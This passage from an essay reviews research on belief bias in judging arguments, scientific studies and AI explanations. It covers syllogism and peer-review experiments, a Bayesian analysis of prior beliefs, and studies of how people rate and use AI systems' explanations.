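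Believability does affect accuracy in some cases. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found this effect for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they also found it for people with higher cognitive ability and for those with unlimited time. People who can barely tell valid arguments from invalid ones have little accuracy to lose. On the selective processing theory, people look for evidence for a believable conclusion and against an unbelievable one, and looking for counter-evidence is a good way to find out that an argument is invalid. That search takes time and ability, so able people with plenty of time would benefit most from it, and only when they disbelieve the conclusion. An organisation would want such people to check an AI system's complicated rationales, but they may be more like the handler's colleague,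 who let bad arguments through when he agreed with them.

"Readiness to say yes" is also only one interpretation of the main finding. Trippas and colleagues point out that signal detection theory can't distinguish between a person who applies a looser standard when the conclusion is believable and a person to whom all arguments for believable conclusions seem stronger, because both would give the same answers. They might respond differently to advice, though, since a person can decide to apply a stricter standard but may be unable to change how strong an argument seems.

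### Arguments about abortion and gun control

AI rationales are rarely syllogisms. Like most arguments outside logic textbooks, the handler's two premises about the river make the conclusion, refusal, reasonable without guaranteeing that it is right. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) reports three experiments on such arguments. Participants rated how far they believed eight political claims, such as "Abortion should be legal", and the quality of one argument about each. The arguments were good or bad in the first two experiments, and good, inconsistent or based on authority in the third.

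The good arguments summarised points from an educational website that presents both sides of political disputes. The bad arguments in the earlier experiments relied on weak evidence and contained common fallacies, such as assuming the conclusion or appealing to a view's popularity. But the researchers had not chosen the fallacies systematically, so a low rating did not show which flaw people had noticed.

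*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three-way comparison of good, inconsistent and authority-based arguments, all 75 words long. The good argument for legal abortion explained how the former rule in the United States balanced a pregnant woman's right to control her body against an unborn child's right to life. The inconsistent argument started with the safety of abortion, then warned that abortion makes human lives seem disposable, and then returned to women's rights. The authority-based argument relied mainly on President Biden's support for abortion rights. There were matching arguments against legal abortion.

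The 152 participants, all living in the United States, rated their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale and the quality of each argument on a six-point scale. They distinguished good arguments from bad ones, rating good arguments on average 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than authority-based ones. But each additional point of belief in a claim also raised the argument's rating by about 0.325 points. That comes to 1.95 points across the full belief scale, more than the largest difference between kinds of argument.

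Asking people for their opinions first might have pushed them to rate arguments in line with those opinions. Deans-Browne and Singmann tested this by varying whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments, in a version of the task that made its procedure very clear. The order made no difference to the agreement effect, so asking reviewers for their opinions last would probably not remove it.

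In a further study, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 people to rate good and inconsistent arguments by how well the evidence supported the conclusion (*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*). These instructions come closer to asking about support alone, yet ratings still rose by 1.2 points from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement on the belief scale, compared with a 0.68-point difference between good and inconsistent arguments.

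The researchers also tested a possible cause of the agreement effect. An argument people agree with may remind them of other points in its favour, and they may then give the argument credit for those points. If so, they should later tend to "remember" agreeable statements whether or not the argument contained them. In a surprise memory test, participants showed no such tendency overall. It appeared only for inconsistent arguments, and was about a quarter of a point on a six-point confidence scale. The agreement effect therefore does not seem to come from people confusing what they read with what they already knew.

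### How much more does agreement count?

Deans-Browne and Singmann conclude that prior beliefs affect these ratings at least as much as the quality of the argument does. The table shows that the size of the difference depends on what the researchers compare. The last column gives the number of steps on the belief scale that would change a rating as much as the difference in quality did.

| Study and comparison | Agreement effect, end to end | Quality effect | Ratio | Steps of belief equal to the quality effect |
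|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues: good against authority-based | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Deans-Browne and colleagues: good against inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues: good against inconsistent | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The ratio nearly doubles within a single experiment when inconsistent arguments replace authority-based ones. It would presumably fall with worse arguments, such as ones about an unrelated topic, because the quality effect would grow, and rise with subtler flaws. Reviewers of AI rationales may more often face subtle flaws, because a fluent system seldom produces an obviously bad argument.

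The agreement effect in the table also compares people who think a claim extremely true with people who think it extremely false. Someone who leans slightly towards a claim is only two steps on the scale from someone who leans slightly against it. In the 2024 study, their ratings of the same argument would differ by about 0.65 points, less than half the difference between a good argument and an authority-based one. Agreement therefore outweighs quality for people with strong opinions but not for people with mild ones. If the handler has only a hunch that the insurer should pay, she has less to correct for than these ratios imply.

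It is also unclear to what extent participants were judging how well the premises supported the conclusion. People in the syllogism experiments were told to assume that the premises were true, but those in the 2024 study were asked only to judge the quality of each argument. Part of the agreement effect may therefore reflect disagreement about the premises. Whether it is rational to let prior beliefs count in this way is a separate question.

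The study's classification of arguments as good or bad is also debatable. An appeal to authority is not always a bad argument. Harris and colleagues (2016), whom Deans-Browne and colleagues cite, found that its perceived quality depends on how trustworthy and expert the authority seems. A participant who trusts Biden on abortion might reasonably have seen more in the argument than one who doesn't. A reader could also see the opposing point in the middle of an inconsistent argument as a sign of fairness. Deans-Browne and colleagues reply that these arguments did not present two points of view in an organised way, and participants did rate them below the good ones.

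Other evidence suggests that the agreement effect extends beyond these materials. Wolfe and Kurby (2017), also cited by Deans-Browne and colleagues, used single-sentence arguments whose premises were either relevant or irrelevant to the claim. People easily told the two kinds apart, but their beliefs still affected their ratings. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 840 British adults, who all saw the same arguments. People favourable to immigrants rated pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, while opponents rated anti-immigrant arguments as stronger. However, much of the recent work comes from one research group. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, lists a single replication, by the same group.

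The American studies recruited participants online and used topics that bitterly divide people, so the agreement effect may be smaller for a less political dispute, such as one about a burst pipe. It probably wouldn't vanish, because belief bias was also large for the claim that some cigarettes are not addictive, which has little to do with most people's politics.

None of these studies directly settles whether agreement makes people worse at telling good everyday arguments from bad ones. The 2024 and 2025 studies found no sign of this, as the gap between people's ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. But these analyses compared differences in rating points, and the dispute over syllogisms showed that results can depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, an early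 version of the work by Deans-Browne and Singmann, analysed the same data in two ways. A linear model found no effect of belief on how well people told good arguments from bad ones. A signal detection analysis found that people did this better when their beliefs were stronger, which was not the direction the researchers had expected.

### Who manages to set agreement aside?

These results are all averages, and an organisation choosing reviewers would want to know whether some people do better than others. Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed the Argument Evaluation Test for this purpose in *Reasoning independently of prior belief and individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (1997). Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and take it seriously. In the test, as Deans-Browne and colleagues describe it, people judge the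 strength of one-sentence arguments in a conversation. Stanovich and West first used their own intuition to decide which arguments were strong, then confirmed their judgments with ratings from eight philosophy experts.

A researcher who has an expert panel's ratings and each reviewer's own opinions can measure how closely the reviewer's ratings follow the experts' ratings and how closely they follow her opinions. Suppose one reviewer's ratings rise by 0.8 points for each point the experts award and by 0.1 for each step of agreement with the conclusion, while another's rise by 0.2 for each expert point and 0.6 for each step of agreement. The first reviewer is mostly responding to the argument and the second to the conclusion. Both measures are needed, because a reviewer who gave every argument the same grade would show no influence of opinion but would still be useless as a reviewer.

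Stanovich and West found that, overall, people's beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did. Thompson and Evans found the same pattern in 2012. The arguments were single sentences, and eight philosophers' ratings served as the key to their quality. The results agree with later studies of political arguments, which used quite different materials, and they have a similar weakness. The philosophers' agreement makes the key reliable, but they may share opinions that affect their ratings, so the key may not be neutral.

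A test of this kind needs many items. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, each of the 32 students judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of these arguments, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Students who accepted one argument despite its conclusion were hardly more likely than the rest to accept the other, so using a single argument to select people would mean choosing almost at random.

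## Do expert reviewers do better, and is it wrong to use prior beliefs?

An organisation could respond to the agreement effect by having experts review rationales. A handler with twenty years of experience in flood claims knows which surveyors are careful and which gaps in a file matter. But she also has firmer opinions about floods than a student does, and better grounds for them. Researchers have mostly tested experts through peer review, in which a journal asks specialists, called referees, to judge a paper before publication. A scientific paper resembles a rationale, with methods and data as its premises. The typical experiment gives every referee the same methods but varies the result, so any difference in how they rate the methods can't come from the methods themselves. These ratings combine two judgments, whether to believe the data and how well data of that kind would support the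 conclusion, and provide no evidence about faithfulness.

The best-known experiment of this kind, Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), used lay readers. They were 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. They read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, which the researchers swapped for half the students. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was the better one, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Both groups also said they had become more convinced of their views, but that finding may be less general. HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) describes research by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin in which people did change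 their beliefs when the evidence was of high quality.

### One experiment, five versions

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short paper to 75 guest referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work. Other psychologists had argued that a child who gets prizes for doing puzzles loses interest in them once the prizes stop, which behaviourists strongly denied. The paper described an invented experiment on this question and had five versions. In the first, the rewarded children stayed more interested than the others, as behaviourists would expect. In the second, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph, so that the rewarded children lost interest. The third had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, with a discussion that favoured the behaviourists in one and their critics in the other.

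The paper also contained an accidental mistake. Its methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and its results table listed twelve. Mahoney counted how many of the 67 referees who replied had noticed. The referees' ratings in the table run from 0 to 6. For methodology, 2 means "marginal" and 4 means "adequate". For the recommendation, 2 means accept with major revisions and 4 means accept with minor revisions.

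| Version of the paper | Methodology | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards helped | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Rewards did harm | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favours rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion opposes rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated the methods as adequate when they led to the expected result, but as little better than marginal when they led to the opposite one. They were also much more likely to notice the mistake when the result was unwelcome. Average ratings for the topic's relevance were about 5 in every group, so the unwelcome result did not lower every rating.

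The percentages in this famous result come from small groups, with 3 of 12 referees noticing the mistake in the welcome version and 10 of 14 in the unwelcome one. Mahoney inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. Differences in methodology ratings across all five versions were not statistically significant, although the planned comparison between the first two was. In the last two rows, more referees noticed the mistake when the discussion took their side, which fits poorly with the idea that referees look for faults in whatever they disagree with. Both that difference, between groups of 13 and 14, and part of the more famous one could easily be due to chance.

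The referees also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their methodology ratings scored 0.03, so one referee's rating barely predicted another's rating of the same pages. The referees did not realize how little they agreed. When Mahoney later asked them to predict the score, their average guess was 0.69.

### Telepathy, astrology and bone surgery

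Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran two studies on people whose opinions were easier to establish. In the first, advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. The second surveyed working scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. They read about an invented telepathy experiment in which a "sender" tries to transmit an image to a "receiver" in another place. Koehler varied the experiment's result and quality, for example how well it separated the two people and whether the judges knew the right answer.

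*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, summarises the survey. Of 195 parapsychologists, 38 per cent (about 74) replied, as did 30 per cent (about 39) of 131 sceptics. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results they believed. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Because fewer than four in ten replied, the sample may overrepresent those who felt most strongly.

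In both of Koehler's studies, the agreement effect was larger for general verdicts, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This matters for anyone who writes a review form, because a specific question leaves a reviewer less room to let the result influence her answer.

*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) tested many more experts, 711 psychologists, in an online experiment. Each psychologist evaluated one short summary of a study that used either astrology or the "Big Five", a standard set of personality traits, to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or sharing money. In the best version of the astrology study, three astrologers rated the horoscopes of 187 students; in the worst, one astrologer rated 27. The predictions succeeded for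 either 15 behaviours or only 2, and chance alone would produce about 2 successes in 40 tests at the usual significance threshold. The psychologists tended to rate the research higher when it found that astrology failed.

It is hard to call this a fault. A psychologist who reads a summary reporting that horoscopes predict whether students go on diets has excellent reason to suspect a flaw that the summary doesn't mention. The experiment therefore shows an agreement effect in experts, but not that they reasoned badly.

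Emerson and colleagues (2010) studied a different preference, for positive findings. They sent an invented clinical trial to referees of two orthopaedic journals, and 210 of 238 returned reviews. One version had a positive main result, and the other showed no difference between the treatments. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that referees recommended the positive version more often (97.3 per cent against 80.0). They also gave its methods a higher average score (8.24 against 7.53), although both versions had the same methods, and found fewer of the errors the researchers had planted in it (0.41 per referee against 0.85).

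These referees had no known stake in the answer, so the trial does not measure an agreement effect. It does confirm, with three times as many people as Mahoney had, that experts can find fewer errors in identical methods when the result is more appealing. The preference for positive results varied by journal. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, referees at one journal recommended the positive version 98 per cent of the time and the other version 71 per cent. At the second journal, the figures were 97 and 90 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

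Other evidence also suggests caution about the size of such effects. Discover magazine reports that Elson, Huff and Utz found a preference for significant results, but not a large one, in a preregistered field experiment on peer review. The few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found a larger preference. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts describing controlled trials. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), which is compatible both with no preference and with one that nearly doubles the odds. Editors also make the final decision, and they may correct for some of their referees' preference for positive results.

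### What expertise changes

The studies above tested experts without a lay comparison group. Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* found much the same pattern when 94 people predicted a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose prediction came true rated the methods more highly. But the materials and rating scales differ too much between studies to tell whether experts are more or less biased than lay people.

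In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) asked scientists and undergraduates to judge imaginary findings that varied in design and strength. Beliefs about the hypothesis affected everyone's evaluations, but particularly the scientists'. All participants recognised weak correlational results, but only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental ones. If this holds up, expertise makes reviewers more sensitive to the strength of evidence without reducing the agreement effect, and may even increase that effect. A poster's abstract is weak support for this, but the result is plausible because people acquire both skills and opinions when they learn a subject.

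Experts can also favour a paper without reading it any less carefully. The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) describes a trial in which 119 referees reviewed a manuscript with its prestigious authors either named or concealed. Referees recommended acceptance 87 per cent of the time when they saw the names and 68 per cent when they did not, but they found planted errors equally often in both groups. The names seem to have made them more lenient, like the handler in the four-cell example, who approved arguments for refusal more readily but could still tell good ones from bad. In the trial by Emerson and colleagues, referees missed more errors when they liked the result, which looks more like her colleague's problem.

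That comparison counts only hits, the planted errors that referees found. Measuring sensitivity also requires counting false alarms, which here would be complaints about passages with nothing wrong in them, because a referee who complains more about everything will also find more of the planted errors. Whether reviewers are worse at detecting errors in rationales they welcome or just complain less about them, those errors are more likely to get past an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch them.

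Experts also rate the reasons for a decision more highly when they want that decision. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reports that authors rated reviews recommending acceptance of their papers 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending rejection. The gap also appeared when they rated how well reviewers had substantiated their points, which is close to judging how well reasons support a conclusion. These authors had a personal interest in the outcome, so the gap does not come from prior beliefs alone. A clinician reading an AI system's reasons for overruling her diagnosis would have a similar interest.

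### A surprising result is evidence about the study

It is sensible to use what you already know to judge whether a report is reliable. If a friend says she saw a fox in the garden, most people believe her, but if she says she saw a wolf, they wonder whether she was mistaken. The question is whether referees and other reviewers may do the same, even though the agreement effect has so far looked like a failing.

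Bayes' rule makes this exact. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence, based on how probable the hypothesis was before and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extend the rule to reports from sources that may be unreliable. In their model, the content of a report depends on whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, and these two factors are independent before the report arrives.

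Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent sure that a claim is false. She reads the methods of a study that tests it and judges that there is an 80 per cent chance that the study is reliable. A reliable study would report the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while an unreliable one might as well toss a coin. She then turns the page and learns that the study found the claim to be true. The probability of each combination that could have led to this report is:

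| | Study reliable | Study unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.036 | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005 |
| Claim false | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.076 | 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.095 |

These add up to 0.212, the probability she would have given to such a report beforehand. Since she now knows that the study did report this, she divides by that total:

P(study reliable | report) = (0.036 + 0.076) / 0.212 ≈ 0.53

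P(claim true | report) = (0.036 + 0.005) / 0.212 ≈ 0.19

Her confidence in the study falls from 80 to 53 per cent, although she has found nothing wrong with its methods. But her belief in the claim rises from 5 to 19 per cent, so she has not ignored the evidence. If the study had found the claim to be false, her confidence in the study would have risen to 87 per cent by the same calculation. A perfectly consistent reviewer's confidence in a study can therefore differ by 34 percentage points depending on its result.

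The gap depends on how strong her opinion is. A reviewer who is only 70 per cent sure that the claim is false would end up at 73 or 84 per cent, depending on what the study found, while one with no opinion would stay at 80 per cent either way. Koehler also found a larger agreement effect among scientists with stronger beliefs, and he argues that such effects may be defensible on Bayesian grounds. But a less rational bias would probably also grow with conviction, so we can't use this pattern to distinguish it from Bayesian reasoning.

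Some of Mahoney's referees rated a version without results, which serves as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, methodology ratings were 1.0 point lower when the result was unwelcome and 0.8 points higher when it was welcome. In the worked example, the surprising result lowers confidence in the study by 27 points, while the expected one raises it by only 7. The two shifts in the referees' ratings were closer in size than the example would predict, which suggests that some referees gave the welcome result more credit than it deserved. But the groups were small, and a rating from 0 to 6 is not a probability.

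The peer-review experiments described here can't establish how much of the agreement effect is rational, because that would require knowing how sure each referee was and how often she thought such studies go wrong. Bayes' rule also doesn't require a prior to be well founded, so a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure for bad reasons can follow it perfectly and still reject a sound study. One dissertation did compare experts' belief changes with a Bayesian model. McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists for their beliefs about published effects before and after showing them the results of large replication studies. Their beliefs moved towards the new evidence, but by less than the model prescribed.

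### Where a reviewer may use her prior beliefs

The Bayesian defence applies to judgments about whether a study is reliable and whether a premise is true. If the surveyor reports river water in a house on a hill, the handler may doubt the report because of the hill, and would be careless not to. She may also check a surprising report more thoroughly than an expected one. In the worked example, the chance that the study is unreliable is 47 per cent after the surprising result and 13 per cent after the expected one. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look harder at the surprising result, which could explain why referees found more errors in results they did not like. But prior beliefs can't justify a claim that eight children divide evenly into threes, and a referee who certifies the methods of a welcome paper without checking them has still failed at that task.

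The defence does not apply to support. Hahn and colleagues measure how informative evidence is by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the worked example, a reviewer judging support supposes that the study is reliable, so the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The calculation does not use her prior belief in the claim. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure that the claim is true and one who is 95 per cent sure that it is false should therefore both arrive at 9. The first should now be over 99 per cent sure of the claim and the second should give it a probability of 32 per cent, but they have no reason to grade the support differently.

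If the reviewer does not assume that the study is reliable, she has to average over both possibilities. Using her initial 80 per cent probability that it is reliable, the report has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82 if the claim is true and 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.18 if it is false. The ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6. She should use this lower ratio when deciding what to believe, and it accounts for the rise from 5 to 19 per cent. The ratio of 9 measures the strength of the evidence on the assumption that the study is reliable. If reviewers are asked only how strong the evidence is, their answers will be a mixture of the two.

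Ordinary readers take the source into account when a question invites it. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced a listener should be by arguments such as that a drug is safe because experiments had found no side effects. Students gave higher ratings when there were fifty experiments instead of one, and when the speaker had read about them in the journal *Science* instead of a circular email. A reliable source and strong evidence together raised ratings by more than their separate effects would suggest, as the Bayesian model predicts. It was reasonable for the students to trust *Science* more than the email. Whether reviewers should trust an AI system because it is usually right is a separate question.

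Expert knowledge can still help a reviewer judge how well a premise supports a conclusion. The handler needs to know how courts interpret "river flooding" before she can say how strongly the evidence about the river supports refusing the claim. Her opinion that this family deserves the money doesn't help her judge that, because it is about the conclusion and not its connection to the premise.

### Counting the same prior twice

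A reviewer who uses her prior correctly has to use it only once. In the worked example, her doubt about the claim has already lowered her confidence in the study to 53 per cent. Suppose she now thinks, "This study is only 53 per cent likely to be reliable, and the claim was improbable to begin with," and works out what to believe from those two figures. The ratio becomes:

(0.53 × 0.90 + 0.47 × 0.50) / (0.53 × 0.10 + 0.47 × 0.50) ≈ 2.5

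She starts again from 5 per cent and ends up at about 11 per cent instead of 19. This is a mistake because the 53 per cent already includes her doubt about the claim, so she has counted that doubt twice, first against the study and then against its finding.

The error grows as evidence accumulates. If three independent studies of this kind all report that the claim is true, a reviewer who calculates correctly should raise her confidence in it from 5 to 83 per cent. A reviewer who double-counts each time reaches only 58 per cent. This second reviewer would think she is open-minded, since every study has moved her in the right direction, but she needs more evidence than she should to change her mind.

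Two people can count the same prior belief twice without either of them reasoning badly. Suppose the handler marks a rationale down because floods are rare on that street. Her manager sees the low grade, remembers that floods are rare there, and becomes more doubtful still, so the rarity of floods has counted twice. If the handler had graded support alone and recorded her doubt about the river separately, the manager could have seen what the grade already included.

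### Judges who review other people's reasons

Courts face a similar problem, because judges often review decisions that the law assigns to someone else. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The Canadian Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for children of foreign governments' representatives or employees. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada used his case to restate how judges should review such decisions.

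Under the usual standard, called reasonableness, a judge starts with the official's reasons and asks whether they are coherent and whether the relevant facts and law justify the decision. She should not ask what she would have decided in the official's place, or normally reweigh the evidence. Checking whether the reasons justify the decision is close to judging support, but these restrictions limit how far she may judge the premises. A judge can therefore uphold a decision even if she would have decided the other way. The Registrar's decision was not upheld, because the Registrar had failed to justify reading the exception so broadly, given its wording, its purpose and earlier court decisions.

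*Vavilov* shows that a legal system can define this task and require judges to perform it, but it doesn't show that they succeed. The students in the syllogism experiments also had clear instructions, and they still accepted most of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A judge who thinks a young man should keep his citizenship may find gaps in the reasons for cancelling it that she would have overlooked in reasons for letting him keep it. To test this, researchers would have to give judges equally coherent reasons for outcomes they favour and outcomes they oppose, as Mahoney did with referees.

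## What do people's ratings of AI explanations measure?

Researchers who study AI explanations usually don't know in advance how good the explanations are, as they would if they had written them for the test. Many show people an explanation, ask how good, helpful or convincing it is, and report the average rating as a property of the explanation. Suppose the claims handler gives the two sentences about the river four points out of five. Her score could reflect how strongly the river supports refusal, how likely she thinks it is that the river flooded, or simply that she would have refused the claim herself.

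Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They also rejected another method, in which researchers collect correct answers or good reasons from people and score a system's explanations by how well they match. When a system gets an answer wrong, a faithful explanation has to show the bad reasons that led to it, and those won't match the reasons a sensible person would choose. A method that always highlighted sensible words would therefore score higher than one that exposed the mistake.

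Their paper does describe one way for people to help test faithfulness. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 that researchers show people an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the system's output. Wrong predictions by people who rely on the explanation count against its faithfulness. Researchers can check these predictions against the system's actual output, which they can't do with ratings, but it is harder to establish whether people based their predictions on the explanation.

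### Predicting a system that is usually right

A person can often predict an accurate system's answer by working out the right answer herself, so she can score well without learning anything from the explanation. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) examines how much this distorts comparisons between types of explanation. The systems in the study answered questions by picking out words from a short passage, and the explanations highlighted the ten words that most influenced the answer.

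They compared two ways of finding those words. The simpler one, gradients, calculates how much the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along a path from an empty input to the actual text. It was meant to correct known faults of the simpler method.

The researchers then added two controls. One was a deliberately poor model, trained to answer with the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it should answer "recorded", not "9th century". The other was a set of adversarial examples, which are passages with an extra sentence that tends to mislead models but not people. In both cases, participants who expected the model to answer correctly would often be wrong.

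The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer. They saw the real answer after each question, and the researchers dropped each person's first 15 questions as practice.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Poor model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
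| Poor model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Researchers who tested only the good model on ordinary passages, as in earlier studies, would have recommended integrated gradients. But with the poor model, the simpler method did better by a statistically significant 11 points on ordinary passages and by 9 points on misleading ones.

González and colleagues attribute the problem to belief bias, though in a different form from the syllogism experiments, where people judged an argument by its conclusion. Here, participants gave the answer they believed was right instead of predicting the model's. Without highlights, those who saw the poor model on ordinary passages gave the correct answer 48 per cent of the time and the model's answer only 16 per cent, even though they kept seeing the model's actual answers.

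With the good model, integrated gradients also raised the share of participants who gave the *correct* answer on ordinary passages from 46 to 88 per cent. Highlights that include the answer help people find it, so part of the improvement in predicting the model may have come from that help and not from any insight into how the model worked.

In the second task, which resembled a decision that companies face, participants saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better in general use. When the choice was between the good and the poor model, they were right 89 per cent of the time with gradients and 95 per cent with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the poor model with a mediocre one, which still scored about 20 points below the good one on a standard measure of accuracy. Participants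 were now right 85 per cent of the time with gradients but 52 per cent with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

After each choice, participants wrote down how they expected the worse model to fail. In the comparison with the mediocre model, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in about half of their comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15 per cent of those on gradients. This could be because the method picked the wrong words, or because the model really relied on words that seem irrelevant to a person. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was the more faithful method, and suggest that an engineer looking for faults might have found it more useful than their participants did.

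The 123 participants were split across twelve conditions, about ten in each, so a few unusual people could have moved some of these figures. The models are also far simpler than current ones. But whichever kind of highlight is better, a ranking of explanations based only on accurate models can reverse once a model behaves in ways people don't expect, which is when a reviewer most needs the explanation.

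### Ratings and usefulness

If ratings don't measure faithfulness, they might still identify the explanations that help people most. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with 136 people, who each judged whether eight answers to questions about short texts were correct. The researchers did not tell participants that half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words that a program had highlighted by analysing the model. Others saw highlights that an earlier group of people had made to justify their own answers, but the researchers presented these as an AI system's work too.

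Participants found the human highlights much more helpful, rating them an average of 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. Yet the human highlights could not have been faithful to any AI system's process, because no AI system had produced them or the answers they explained.

The much higher helpfulness ratings did not come with a detectable gain in accuracy either. Integrated gradients scored lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but people who saw it judged 97 of 120 answers correctly (81 per cent), the highest share of any group. Those who saw human highlights judged 92 of 128 correctly (72 per cent). The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and people who saw no highlights did about as well as the best group, with 95 of 120 correct, so these results don't show that bad explanations help. Pafla and colleagues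 suggest that unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more closely, and participants did spend longer on those answers. They might also have given up on the highlights and read the text.

Participants who trusted the AI system more tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). This is partly because half of the answers were wrong by design, so someone who accepted everything would score 50 per cent. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same person would score 95 per cent, and distrust would lower performance. The negative correlations therefore rule out using trust or perceived helpfulness as a stand-in for performance, but they don't show that trust is generally harmful.

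Whether the answer was correct affected people's ratings of explanation quality more than the type of explanation did. The agreement effect could explain this, if participants rated explanations higher because they accepted the answers. But the explanations may also have differed in quality. Each one supported the answer it came with, so good reasons were harder to give for wrong answers, and some of those explanations probably were worse. Separating the two possibilities would require good explanations of wrong answers and bad explanations of right ones, which Pafla and colleagues recommend for future studies.

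They also describe "explanation confirmation bias", in which people judge highlights by whether they would have chosen the same words. The researchers noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. They thought highlights were good when the words matched their own choices and were frustrated when they didn't. Such a rating measures how closely the highlights match what the reader would have chosen.

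### Explanations that fit what people already believe

Explanations can also change what people believe, and the change depends on their prior beliefs. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) studied this in two experiments with paid decisions. In one, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with borrowers, knowing only ten traits of each, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. For some decisions, everyone saw an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. In half of the conditions, participants also saw a chart of how much each trait had contributed to the prediction.

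Participants first believed that agreeable borrowers repay, and to a lesser extent that patient ones do and competitive ones don't. The charts supported the beliefs about patience and competitiveness but showed that agreeableness hardly affected the system's output. While the charts were visible, participants gave less weight to agreeableness. After the researchers took the system away, participants relied on agreeableness as before, but they kept the extra weight on patience and competitiveness.

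People who saw the charts made the more profitable choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for people who saw only the predictions. This was mostly because those with the charts turned down very competitive borrowers whom the system had correctly expected to repay. The gap remained after both groups stopped receiving the system's help. The charts seem to have strengthened an opinion that people already held too strongly.

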